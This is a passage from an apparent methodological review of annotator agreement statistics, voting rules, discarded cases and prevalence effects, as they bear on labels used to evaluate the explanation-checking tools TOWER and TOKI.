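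AC1 also depends on the class proportions. Suppose two annotators each recognise 90% of the untrustworthy predictions and wrongly reject 5% of the trustworthy ones, and their errors are unrelated. If half of the predictions are untrustworthy, kappa and AC1 are both about 0.72. If only 6% are untrustworthy, kappa falls to 0.45 and AC1 rises to 0.88, although the annotators' skill hasn't changed.

The fall in kappa reflects a real loss of reliability in the labels, even though the annotators have not changed. When half of the predictions are untrustworthy, about 95% of the cases that one of these annotators rejects are in fact untrustworthy. When only 6% of the predictions are untrustworthy, that share drops to about 53%, because the annotator also wrongly rejects some of the many trustworthy cases. A low kappa in a skewed set can therefore be misleading about the annotators' skill, but it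 should be taken seriously when the rejected cases are to serve as ground truth.

TOWER and TOKI are in the latter position, because they are designed to find untrustworthy predictions. The specific agreement on "untrustworthy" is probably the most useful number for them, followed by kappa. Adding AC1 does no harm, but on its own it could make the labels look dependable when the annotators agree on almost nothing except the easy majority class.

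### The weakness of fixed thresholds

Many researchers interpret a coefficient with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, although Landis and Koch called its divisions arbitrary. On this scale, agreement is poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

On this scale, the agreement in the skewed example is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, so a researcher could get either label by choosing the coefficient. In the other example, the agreement between equally skilled annotators is "substantial" or "moderate" by kappa, depending on how many untrustworthy predictions their set contains.

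A threshold also hides how uncertain the estimate is. The usual large-sample formula gives the kappa of 0.23 a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.56, which spans four of the six categories. The formula is crude when one class has so few cases, but a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Kappa would have been about 0.10 if the annotators had differed on one of the two cases that both called untrustworthy, and about 0.35 if they had agreed on one more.

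### Three or more annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who have both labelled every case. Fleiss' kappa extends this to any fixed number of labels per case, even if different people labelled different cases. It uses the share of annotator pairs that agree on each case and estimates chance agreement from the overall proportions of the labels. It would suit TOKI's direct labels, where three people judged each explanation.

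Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows for missing labels and for ordered ratings, where a 4 and a 5 differ less than a 1 and a 5. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect if the same ratings were distributed over the cases at random. With unordered labels and no gaps, alpha is usually close to Fleiss' kappa. In the skewed example it is 0.24, so it is just as sensitive to a dominant class.

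This flexibility could mislead someone analysing TOWER's labels. A third person labelled only the cases on which the first two annotators disagreed, so including the third label would give those cases more weight than the rest. The calculation should use only the first two labels for each case.

### A near-zero alpha among high ratings

Ratings can cluster at one end of a scale, just as labels can cluster in one class. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a system that answers questions using articles from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators independently scored 100 answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether the retrieved articles supported the answer's claims, whether the answer addressed the question, and whether the articles were relevant.

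| What the annotators rated | Mean rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claims | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Relevance of the articles | 4.21 | 0.60 |

Hussain and Nielbo call the value of 0.01 an artefact of ratings close to the maximum. They are right that such ratings leave little expected disagreement, so a few differences can lower alpha to zero. They also say that even perfectly consistent annotators would score about 0 if nearly every answer received the same rating, but this contradicts the formula. If the annotators never differ, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1, unless every rating in the set is identical, in which case Dₑ is also 0 and alpha is undefined.

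Suppose three annotators each rate 100 answers, giving 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4. Alpha is 1 if all three mark down the same five answers, and about −0.05 if each marks down a different five. The mean is 4.95 either way. The alpha of 0.01 therefore suggests that the three annotators had no common view of which answers fell short, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that most answers had good support.

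However, the annotators' average scores for support had a rank correlation of 0.59 with an AI model's scores, which would be surprising if the averages were pure noise. Some annotators may have been stricter than others, which lowers alpha but has less effect on how the averages rank. Checking this would require the individual ratings.

The same question arises for the labels of TOWER and TOKI, most of which are "trustworthy". Annotators can agree that most explanations are trustworthy without agreeing on which ones are not.

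### A study that chose AC1

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, chose AC1 to avoid the effect of skew. They tested multimodal AI models that judge whether an answer to a question about an image is correct, and found that a plausible explanation makes the models more likely to accept a wrong answer. Four annotators independently rated 60 items to check the test material, without knowing each explanation's source or experimental condition.

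The annotators answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the question made sense for the image, and whether the answer recorded as correct was correct. A majority said yes to the first for 98.3% of the items and to the second for 93.2%. Cai and colleagues reported AC1 instead of alpha because they considered alpha artificially low when so many answers were the same. AC1 was 0.88 for the first question and 0.85 for the second.

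These figures are compatible with careful work but don't demonstrate it, because four people who each said yes to a random 94% of the items would reach an AC1 of about 0.87. A reader would need the individual answers to rule out random answering.

They also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for readability and for coherence, meaning how well it read as reasoning for the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Cai and colleagues measured agreement on these scales with AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near matches. AC2 was 0.70 for readability but only 0.50 for coherence, which is the closer of the two to a judgement of plausibility.

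Despite the lower agreement, the coherence ratings gave Cai and colleagues the separation they needed between plausible explanations, which averaged 4.54, and deliberately empty or irrelevant ones, which averaged 1.92. Averages over many ratings can separate groups of explanations even when annotators disagree about individual ones. Testing a trustworthiness oracle is more demanding, because each verdict is checked against the label for a single case.

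Cai and colleagues also used a fixed threshold elsewhere in their paper, to judge how far 14 AI models agreed about which persuasion techniques affected them most. The intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical scores, was 0.14 or 0.16, depending on how they had produced the explanations. They called both values poor because Cicchetti's guideline puts the limit for poor agreement at 0.40. Both values are so far below 0.40 that the exact limit hardly matters.

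### Where people agree and disagree about explanations

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is about hate speech, is the study closest to the task of TOWER's annotators. Five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rated 40 explanations of a classifier's predictions from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and complexity (in practice, how clear and helpful the explanation was). They saw each post with its predicted class and the influential words highlighted. The sample included right and wrong predictions, and good and bad explanations.

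Muscato and colleagues describe the agreement as low but give no coefficient for these ratings. They show one explanation on which the raters largely agreed and one on which they did not:

| | Openly abusive post | Post with an implied insult |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Faithfulness | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
| Complexity | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 |

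The abusive post contains a slur against Muslims and words such as "extremists" and "terrorist". The other is about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and the insult is a remark about women bringing sandwiches. The highlighted words included "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", which are harmless on their own. Muscato and colleagues think the raters differed because the hostility depends on context and is open to interpretation.

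If a plausibility rating of 4 or 5 counted as a vote for "trustworthy" and a 1 or 2 as a vote for "untrustworthy", the first explanation would clearly be labeled trustworthy. The second would have two votes on each side, so its label would depend on the annotator who gave it a 3. Two examples can't show how common such cases are, but they suggest that annotators disagree most when a word's relevance depends on its context, which is also when a list of single words is least informative.

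The agreement on the abusive post also calls for some caution. Four of the five raters gave its explanation full marks for faithfulness, but they could not know whether they were right, because they had no access to the classifier's inner workings and could only infer its reasons from the highlighted words. They also gave the explanation good marks for plausibility, even though the eleven highlighted words included "if", "do", "my" and "who".

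Muscato and colleagues also report agreement figures for two existing datasets in which people sorted posts into classes and marked the words that justified their choice. In HateXplain, with three annotators per post, alpha was 0.42 for the classes and 0.49 for the marked words. In a Portuguese dataset, where two experts labelled comments about Brazilian politicians, alpha was 0.75 for the classes and 0.62 for the marked words.

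The words marked by HateXplain's annotators decided the labels for 41% of TOKI's benchmark. With an alpha of 0.49, their disagreement over which words to mark was still about half of what chance would produce, so labels close to the cut-off could easily have been different with other annotators.

### What the TOWER and TOKI papers leave out

Neither the TOWER paper nor the TOKI paper reports an agreement coefficient for its trustworthiness labels. Both describe how they combined the labels, but annotators can reach a majority with very little agreement. Pairwise agreement among TOKI's participants could be anywhere from 33% (if every vote was two to one) to 100%.

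For TOWER, the first two annotators agreed on at most 328 of 343 cases, or 96%. The 343 are the cases left from the original 501 after excluding the 139 with a wrong guess and the 19 that Cho and colleagues discarded by mistake. Of these, 15 received three different labels, so the first two annotators must have disagreed on them. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 328 also needed a third person.

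Suppose it was 30, and all 30 were splits between trustworthy and untrustworthy. The first two annotators would then have agreed on 298 of 343 cases, or 87%. The table compares two very different ways this could have happened, assuming that the 15 cases with three different labels were spread evenly over the possible pairs.

| | The two agreed on all 21 untrustworthy cases | The two agreed on none of the 21 |
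|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Specific agreement on "untrustworthy" | 0.51 | 0 |

The final labels would be identical in both situations. But in one, two people independently rejected each of the 21 explanations, and in the other, every rejection needed a third person's vote. Percentage agreement and AC1 would not show this difference.

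To settle the matter, a reader would first need the raw table of label pairs from before a third person joined. For TOWER, it would have three rows and three columns, because "undefined" was also an option. TOKI would need one table for each of the three pairs of participants. Readers could calculate all the coefficients from these tables, so they would no longer depend on the authors' choice between kappa and AC1. Ideally, the tables would also include the cases that the researchers discarded after a wrong guess, if the annotators labelled them.

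The papers should also state the specific agreement for each class. A single overall figure mostly reflects the trustworthy cases, which far outnumber the untrustworthy ones.

Finally, each figure needs a confidence interval. In the example with 100 cases, the interval for the specific agreement on "untrustworthy" runs from about 0 to 0.60, so the estimate of 0.29 is of little use by itself. Gwet provides variance formulas for AC1 and for a related coefficient for several raters, and they remain valid when the raters' labels are not statistically independent. The usual intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling cases. The uncertainty from the choice of annotators could be larger when only two or three people did the labelling.

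## Majority votes, third annotators and discarded cases

Before scoring a tool, researchers have to reduce the labels for each explanation to one. Cho and colleagues called in a third annotator only when the first two differed, while Nguyen Tung and colleagues always used three annotators and took the label with the most votes. In both cases, the final label doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed, and some of these labels are much less reliable than others.

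### When the third annotator changes the result

The two rules produce the same label as long as the third annotator would judge a case the same way whether or not the first two disagreed. If the first two agree, they already have a majority, and the third can't change the result. If they differ, the third decides under either rule. This remains true with TOWER's extra option, "undefined", because neither rule produces a winner when all three labels differ.

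TOWER's rule needs fewer labels. If each annotator is right in 90% of cases and their errors are unrelated, two annotators will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Only these cases need a third label, so the rule takes 2.18 labels per case on average instead of 3, or 27% fewer. The other 82% never get a third label, though under the same assumptions a third annotator would have disagreed with the first two in about one in nine of them. TOKI's procedure records such cases as two-to-one votes, but they look unanimous under TOWER's.

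The rules stop being equivalent if the third annotator sees the first two labels. Suppose she always sides with the more senior of her two colleagues. The final label is then always his, so the majority label is right 90% of the time, as often as he is alone. Seeing the earlier labels means her vote is no longer independent, but it could also make her label more accurate, especially if the labels come with reasons. For example, an annotator who overlooked that "great" is part of "a great disappointment" can learn this from a colleague who noticed.

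Even a third annotator who can't see the earlier labels may know that she was given a case because the first two annotators disagreed. She might then look harder for a fault, or choose "undefined" more readily. Researchers can prevent this by including some cases on which the first two agreed. Cho and colleagues call their third annotator independent but do not say whether that person saw the earlier labels. In the 15 cases they discarded for lack of agreement, the third annotator chose a label that neither of the others had given, which is weak evidence that the annotator worked independently.

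Sometimes the person who settles a disagreement between annotators is one of those annotators. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, sorted 144 workshop papers by the aspects of trustworthy AI they addressed. One author and two language models labelled every paper separately, and all three agreed completely on 87. The same author then reviewed the other 57 and decided their final labels. In 32 of these, neither model had fully agreed with the author, so a majority vote might have produced different labels. Such a review can correct slips, and Gupta and colleagues rightly measured agreement before it, but the final labels still depend on one person's judgement.

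### What a vote corrects

If three annotators are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. Voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

The 97.2% is an average over cases of very different reliability. When the first two annotators agree, their label is right in about 98.8% of cases. When they differ, the third annotator's vote decides, so the label is right in only 90% of cases, the same rate as for a single annotator.

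The gap is wider when one class is rare. Suppose that 6% of predictions are really untrustworthy, about the share in TOWER's set, and that annotators are right 90% of the time about either class. If all three reject an explanation, they are right in 98% of cases. If two reject it and one accepts it, the rejection is right in only 36%, because the acceptance cancels one rejection and leaves only as much evidence as a single annotator's rejection. The reliability of TOWER's 21 untrustworthy labels therefore depends heavily on how many needed a third vote, which is not reported.

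Majority voting makes labels less accurate when most annotators are wrong. If a classifier relies on an exclamation mark and only 30% of readers notice, a majority of three independent annotators will find this fault in 3 × 0.09 − 2 × 0.027 ≈ 22% of cases, compared with 30% for a single annotator.

The formula also assumes that the annotators make their errors independently. Suppose instead that in half of the cases all three follow a common judgement, which is right 90% of the time, and that in the other half they judge separately. The majority is then right in

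0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.972 = 93.6%

of cases. Adding more annotators of the same kind hardly helps. Five would reach 94.6%, and no number of them could exceed 95%, because the common judgement is still wrong as often as before. A vote removes individual slips but keeps a bias that everyone shares.

Shared errors can't be detected from the labels alone, because they raise agreement while making the majority label less accurate. Two annotators would agree on 82% of cases if all their errors were independent, but on 91% in the example with a common judgement. A researcher who saw 91% and assumed independence would wrongly conclude that each annotator was right about 95% of the time and the majority more than 99% of the time.

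A bias also tends to recur from case to case. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) object in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority voting treats an annotator's judgements of different items as independent, although they often reflect the same attitudes. If different people label different items, the labels may contradict one another, as when one group finds a phrase offensive and another accepts it in a different sentence. The same could happen with explanations if the first two annotators were not always the same pair.

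TOWER's three annotators co-authored the same paper. If one of them misread an importance score, the other two could correct the mistake. But all three had worked on TOWER's hypothesis about related words, which may have led them all to accept or reject many explanations for the same reason. So 93.6% probably fits their situation better than 97.2%, although nobody has measured how often they followed a common judgement. Their knowledge of the tool may also have biased all three.

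Replacing one of the three authors with an outsider would not have solved the problem, because the other two would have outvoted her wherever they shared a mistaken view. Her dissent would at least have been visible in the individual labels if she had been one of the first two annotators.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues state that plurality voting addresses the bias in human annotations. It does when only one of the three participants has the bias, but if two or three share it, the biased label becomes the final one. All three had also received training, which may have made them more consistent but could equally have taught them the same habits.

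### Weighting annotators by their reliability

A majority vote counts all annotators equally, even if one is much better than the others. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, all independently, the majority is right in only 89% of cases. Using the first annotator's labels alone would be more accurate. But researchers usually don't know who is best, because they would need the correct labels to find out.

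In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together. It works in four steps:

1. Take the majority label of each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these answers to estimate how often she accepts trustworthy explanations and how often she rejects untrustworthy ones. Estimate the share of each class as well.
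3. Use these estimates to calculate, for every case, how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

Let s(k) be the estimated share of class k, and r(j, k) the estimated rate at which annotator j gives the label she gave here when the true class is k. In step 3, the probability of class k is proportional to

s(k) · r(1, k) · r(2, k) · r(3, k).

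Suppose trustworthy and untrustworthy explanations are equally common, and the annotator with 95% accuracy rejects an explanation that the two with 70% accuracy accept. Multiplying the rates gives 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.086 for "untrustworthy" and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.025 for "trustworthy". The explanation therefore has about a 78% probability of being untrustworthy, although two of the three annotators accepted it.

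Two annotators give the method very little information. When they disagree, their labels don't show which of them is wrong. With two possible labels, the method has to estimate five numbers: the share of untrustworthy cases and two rates for each annotator. But two annotators can produce only four combinations of labels, and because the shares of those combinations must add up to 100%, they provide only three independent figures.

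When three annotators label every case, as in TOKI's set, their labels give seven figures for estimating seven unknowns. This can be just enough, but it leaves no spare figure for testing whether the annotators' errors are independent. TOWER's third annotator labelled only the contested cases, which, leaving "undefined" aside, gives five figures for the same seven unknowns.

Both sets also contain too few untrustworthy cases. If one of TOKI's participants had rejected 17 of the 19, her estimated rate would be 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 99%. Even that interval assumes that all 19 final labels are correct. The method is much better suited to data from many annotators who have each labelled hundreds of cases.

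Shared bias can make the weighting harmful. If two annotators regularly overlook the same fault, their labels match, and the method tends to treat them as reliable and the person who notices the fault as unreliable. A separate objection, from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, is that such methods still produce a single label and so hide how far the annotators disagreed.

### What the discarded cases contained

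Of the 343 cases that reached this stage, 15 (about 4%) had no majority under TOWER's rule because each had one vote for trustworthy, one for untrustworthy and one for undefined. That number is small compared with the 293 trustworthy cases but not compared with the 21 untrustworthy ones. If all 15 were untrustworthy, the share of untrustworthy cases would be 10.5% instead of 6.1%.

In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li (2026) lost a similar share of their data. They left out 919 of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain, just under 5%, because the three annotators had each chosen a different class. If annotators had only two options, as in TOKI's procedure, cases like TOWER's 15 would have stayed in the set, but each label would have depended on an annotator with no clear opinion.

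The harm from discarding cases depends on why the annotators disagreed. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from variation that remains when everyone judges as well as they can. This variation may arise because the item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, or several answers are reasonable. Discarding a case over a lapse of attention does little more than shrink the test set. Discarding ambiguous cases makes the test easier, because the tool is no longer tested on explanations that people find hard to judge, which developers will still come across when they use it.

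Plank argues that a single correct label makes sense for questions such as whether an image shows a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Judging an explanation can resemble either question. Hardly anyone would accept "Posting" and "Host" as reasons to classify a message as atheism. But in the study by Muscato and colleagues, the five raters between them gave the explanation for the post with the implied insult every plausibility score from 1 to 4.

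A vote can also suppress knowledge that only a minority has. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite interviews with people who labelled tweets about gangs. Annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Such annotators would be rare on an ordinary crowdsourcing platform, so others would outvote them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, calls majority voting one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs.

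This objection matters little for an encyclopaedia entry about a village, but it matters more for posts about mental health and hate speech, which make up most of TOKI's benchmark. If one annotator knows that a harmless-looking word is a coded insult, she will mark it as evidence of hate speech while two others leave it out. The majority rule then discards her label, even though she is better informed.

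The rule for combining marked words can therefore decide a label in TOKI's benchmark. Tsukamoto and Li give an example in which three people mark words in a six-word text. One marks words 1 and 3, another marks 1, 2 and 3, and the last marks 3 and 6. Now suppose that a classifier's explanation consists of words 1, 2, 3 and 5, and apply TOKI's requirement that at least half of the explanation must match:

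| A word counts if it was marked by | Words that count | Precision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three people | 3 | 0.25 | Untrustworthy |
| at least two people | 1, 3 | 0.50 | Trustworthy |
| at least one person | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.75 | Trustworthy |

Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not say how they combined the three annotators' markings in HateXplain. A stricter or looser rule could have changed many of the 3,306 labels they derived from the dataset.

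### Keeping the individual votes

Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with details such as anonymous annotator IDs and the time taken. For TOWER's 328 cases, this would be a short file. Readers could then calculate agreement, apply another voting rule, or check whether one annotator rejected far more explanations than the others.

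There is also evidence that disagreement among annotators contains useful information. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained classifiers on seven yes-or-no tasks, detecting hate speech and each of six emotions. One classifier learned only the majority labels. Another learned to predict each annotator's label separately, then took a vote among its predictions. The second approach did as well or better on all seven tasks, and disagreement among its predicted labels tracked real disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of a classifier's uncertainty did.

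The 18 annotators of the hate speech data labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. TOWER had three annotators and 501 cases, which is too little data to expect to model its annotators in the same way. The emotion data also show that labels can be useful despite strong disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of only 0.27 for that dataset. Researchers have since used such data in public competitions on learning with disagreements, including one in 2023 and one in 2025.

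Individual votes are useful for testing a tool even if nobody trains a model on them. Suppose 80 of 100 cases have a unanimous label and the other 20 have a vote of two to one. Tool A gives the wrong verdict on ten of the unanimous cases, and tool B goes against the majority on ten of the divided ones. Both have an accuracy of 90% against the majority labels, but one annotator agreed with B on each of those ten cases, while no annotator agreed with A on its ten.

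Muscato and colleagues compare "hard" labels, which keep only the majority's choice, with "soft" labels, which keep the shares of the vote, such as 0.67 and 0.33. They also use soft accuracy, which, for a tool that always gives a definite verdict, is the average share of annotators who gave the same answer as the tool. In the example, A scores (70 + 20 × ⅔) / 100 ≈ 83% and B scores (80 + 10 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓) / 100 = 90%. No tool could score more than about 93%, because the annotators disagreed on some cases.

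In Muscato and colleagues' hate speech experiments, the gain from training on soft labels was modest. On HateXplain, the best classifiers trained on hard and on soft labels both reached an accuracy of 70.4%. On the Portuguese dataset, the best classifier reached 90.4% with hard labels and 91.8% with soft labels. They also compared their models' scores on hard and soft measures. The differences were not significant on HateXplain, but most were on the Portuguese data. With only about ten models per dataset, the test could detect only large differences, so the HateXplain result doesn't show that the two kinds of measure are interchangeable.

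They warn that soft measures become unstable when each item has few annotators. This is a serious limitation for TOWER and TOKI. If two out of three people accept an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all comparable readers who would accept it runs from about 9% to 99%. A single two-to-one vote is therefore poor evidence of how divided people are about that explanation, though the average over many cases is more reliable.

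### A definite verdict and the "undefined" option

One could reply that a test oracle must give a definite answer, especially in the automated pipelines where Nguyen Tung and colleagues recommend using TOKI. A program that must accept or reject a new version of a classifier can't act on the information that two thirds of the annotators approved.

This is a good reason for the tool to return a definite verdict, but not for the researchers to throw away the votes. Tools A and B both gave definite verdicts, and the votes still showed which one made the worse mistakes.

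A definite label can also come from a rule other than the majority vote. A developer who fears missing a fault could treat an explanation as untrustworthy if even one of three annotators rejects it. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, independently, this rule catches 99.9% of the untrustworthy predictions, compared with 97.2% for a majority vote. But it also wrongly rejects 27% of the trustworthy ones, compared with 2.8%. Few developers would accept so many false alarms, though some might for a medical classifier. They can choose this rule only if the individual votes are available.

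TOWER's "undefined" option is a compromise. Fourteen cases received it as their final label, which required at least two votes. When one annotator voted "undefined" and the other two voted "trustworthy", the final label did not show the disagreement.

Cho and colleagues could have labelled the 15 discarded cases "undefined" as well, for a total of 29 out of 343, or about 8%. This would have kept the hardest cases in the test, but the label would have covered two different situations. In one, at least two people find the explanation unclear, and better instructions or more context might help them decide. In the other, one person accepts the explanation and another rejects it, so they may have different standards.

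The option also disadvantages TOKI, which never returns "undefined" and so would be wrong on every such case. Reporting separate scores for unanimous cases, divided cases and cases without a majority would be fairer to both tools. Plank notes that some researchers already break down their results by how far the annotators agreed. Separate scores would show whether a tool often contradicts unanimous annotators, which is a clear fault, or errs only on divided cases, where it may be no worse than another human annotator.

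## Choosing the proportions of trustworthy and untrustworthy cases

Separate scores for each kind of case are useful only if the set contains enough of each. A random sample of a good classifier's correct predictions will contain few untrustworthy ones, so researchers may want to select cases in a way that finds more. But annotators who know the intended proportions may adjust their labels to fit them. Cho and colleagues tried to solve both problems by using TOWER's verdicts to select the cases. The resulting labels were still far from balanced, and the selection makes some of TOWER's scores hard to interpret.

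### Two separate aims

If 6% of predictions are untrustworthy, researchers have to label about 1,700 random predictions to find 100 untrustworthy ones. With far fewer, a tool's success rate on untrustworthy cases is very uncertain, even if the annotators are perfect. The imbalance between trustworthy and untrustworthy cases also lowers kappa.

Annotators' expectations about the proportions can also bias their labels. An annotator who believes that half of the cases are untrustworthy and has just accepted ten explanations in a row may start looking for a reason to reject the next one. This ratio-matching is hard to detect afterwards because the labels come out in the proportions that everyone expected.

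Researchers who balance a sample to solve the statistical problem can make the other problem worse, because annotators can aim for the balanced ratio, especially if they helped to design the study.

### Balanced verdicts and unbalanced labels

Cho and colleagues ran TOWER on all 8,000 explained predictions. They then drew the 501 cases at random, requiring each of the three verdicts (trustworthy, untrustworthy and undefined) to make up 33% of the sample, give or take 7.5 percentage points, which is between 128 and 202 cases. They balanced the verdicts because they expected most predictions to be trustworthy, and they allowed a range so that the annotators would not know the exact ratio.

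This balanced TOWER's verdicts but not the human labels, 89% of which were "trustworthy". Balancing by verdict can balance the labels only if the verdicts are mostly right. The published scores and error counts imply the following breakdown of the final 328 cases:

| TOWER's verdict | Cases | Labelled untrustworthy by people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 127 | 3 | 2% |
| Undefined | 127 | 8 | 6% |
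| Untrustworthy | 74 | 10 | 14% |

People were about six times as likely to reject an explanation that TOWER had rejected as one it had accepted, so the verdicts were of some use as a guide. But even a sample made up entirely of explanations that TOWER had rejected would have been only about 14% untrustworthy by the human standard.

A comparison with TOKI suggests that the balancing had little effect on the proportions. For TOKI, Nguyen Tung and colleagues drew 1,000 predictions at random from six datasets that Cho and colleagues had also used for TOWER. On those datasets, people labelled 19 of TOWER's 259 cases untrustworthy (7.3%) and 19 of TOKI's 245 (7.8%). The comparison is rough, because TOKI's participants had no "undefined" option and saw explanations of different lengths.

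Discarding cases also upset the balance among the verdicts. At least 128 of the 501 cases had the verdict "untrustworthy", and only 74 of these remained, a loss of at least 42%. At most 32% of the other cases were lost. A likely reason is that a text with few words pointing to its class is hard for people to classify and also likely to produce an explanation that TOWER rejects. This supports the suspicion that the guess-first step removed many of the predictions that most needed checking.

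### Whether the annotators matched a ratio

If the annotators had aimed for equal thirds, they would have labelled about 109 of the 328 cases untrustworthy, but they labelled 21. This is good evidence that they did not simply reproduce the ratio of the verdicts.

The slack of 7.5 points probably contributed little to this. The annotators wrote the paper, so they presumably knew that about a third of the cases had each verdict. Someone who wanted to reject a third of the explanations could have done so without knowing whether the exact share was 28% or 38%. The slack would have been more useful if the possible range had been much wider, or if someone outside the team had chosen the share and kept it secret.

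A weaker influence is still possible. Perhaps the annotators would have rejected only 12 explanations if they had not expected to find more. The opposite could also have happened, since Cho and colleagues expected most predictions to be trustworthy, and an annotator who expected the same might accept a doubtful explanation. The total of 21 is compatible with either effect. To distinguish them, annotators with different expectations would have to label the same cases.

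### How rarity changes people's judgement

The proportions can affect annotators even if they don't know the intended ratio, because they notice how often they meet each kind of case. Psychologists have found two opposing effects of this.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how well people find things that seldom appear, such as knives in luggage or tumours in X-ray images. Their participants looked for a tool among overlapping photographs. According to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. An annotator with the same tendency would accept more untrustworthy explanations if they were rare.

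Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people may widen a category when its members become rare. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share of blue ones began to fall for some participants. These participants started calling some dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue, while the judgments of those who saw a constant share didn't change.

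The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed participants to be consistent and paid them for it. It also appeared when the share of blue dots fell suddenly, and it reversed when blue dots became more common.

One of the seven studies used a task fairly similar to labelling explanations. Participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones. An annotator who sees fewer and fewer bad explanations might similarly begin to reject doubtful ones she would have accepted earlier.

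Signal detection theory describes both effects as changes in how much evidence a person requires, not in how well she can tell the two kinds of case apart. Let H be the share of untrustworthy explanations that an annotator rejects and F the share of trustworthy ones that she rejects by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)].

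Here d′ is her ability to distinguish the two classes, and c, the criterion, is higher if she needs more evidence before she rejects an explanation. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 explanations are untrustworthy and that d′ is 3, which is a high value:

| Criterion c | Untrustworthy, rejected | Trustworthy, rejected | All rejections | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 21 | 71 | 70% |
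| 0 | 56 | 63 | 119 | 47% |
| −0.5 | 59 | 149 | 208 | 28% |

The number of rejections almost triples from the first row to the last, although the annotator's ability is the same. Most of the added rejections are of trustworthy explanations, because there are so many of them. When untrustworthy cases are rare, a small shift in c can therefore determine whether most of the explanations labeled "untrustworthy" actually are.

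### Feedback determines the direction

Whether people miss rare cases or widen the category seems to depend largely on whether they learn if their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had participants judge whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Each participant did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. After the fall, the 51 participants analysed became less willing to call a dot blue when they had feedback and more willing when they did not.

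Lyu and colleagues suggest an explanation. Without feedback, people can keep track only of their own answers. If they notice they are saying "yes" less often, they may say it more readily to restore the earlier rate. With feedback, they can also see their mistakes. When targets are rare, more of these mistakes are false alarms, so people become more cautious about saying "yes".

The widening effect is less dependable than the dot experiments might suggest. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their test with rounded and bumpy shapes, the category did not widen among participants who had done the task with feedback first. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesions, found that people became more cautious with feedback, but that the widening without feedback was weak and not statistically significant.

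*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results for more practical tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), both experts and novices became more cautious with feedback, but neither group changed its criterion significantly without it.

Caruso and colleagues also combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, people were 1.80 standard deviations more cautious when targets were rare, but their ability to recognise targets did not change significantly. Feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift towards caution. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But these problems are unlikely to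 explain all of such a large effect.

TOWER's annotators received no feedback on their guesses or on their labels, which had no answer key. If judging an explanation is like judging whether a dot is blue, the more likely error is that annotators apply "untrustworthy" too broadly. But they also have to search ten highlighted words for a bad one, and people who search for rare targets tend to miss some of them even without feedback. An experiment with explanations would be needed to find out which error is more likely.

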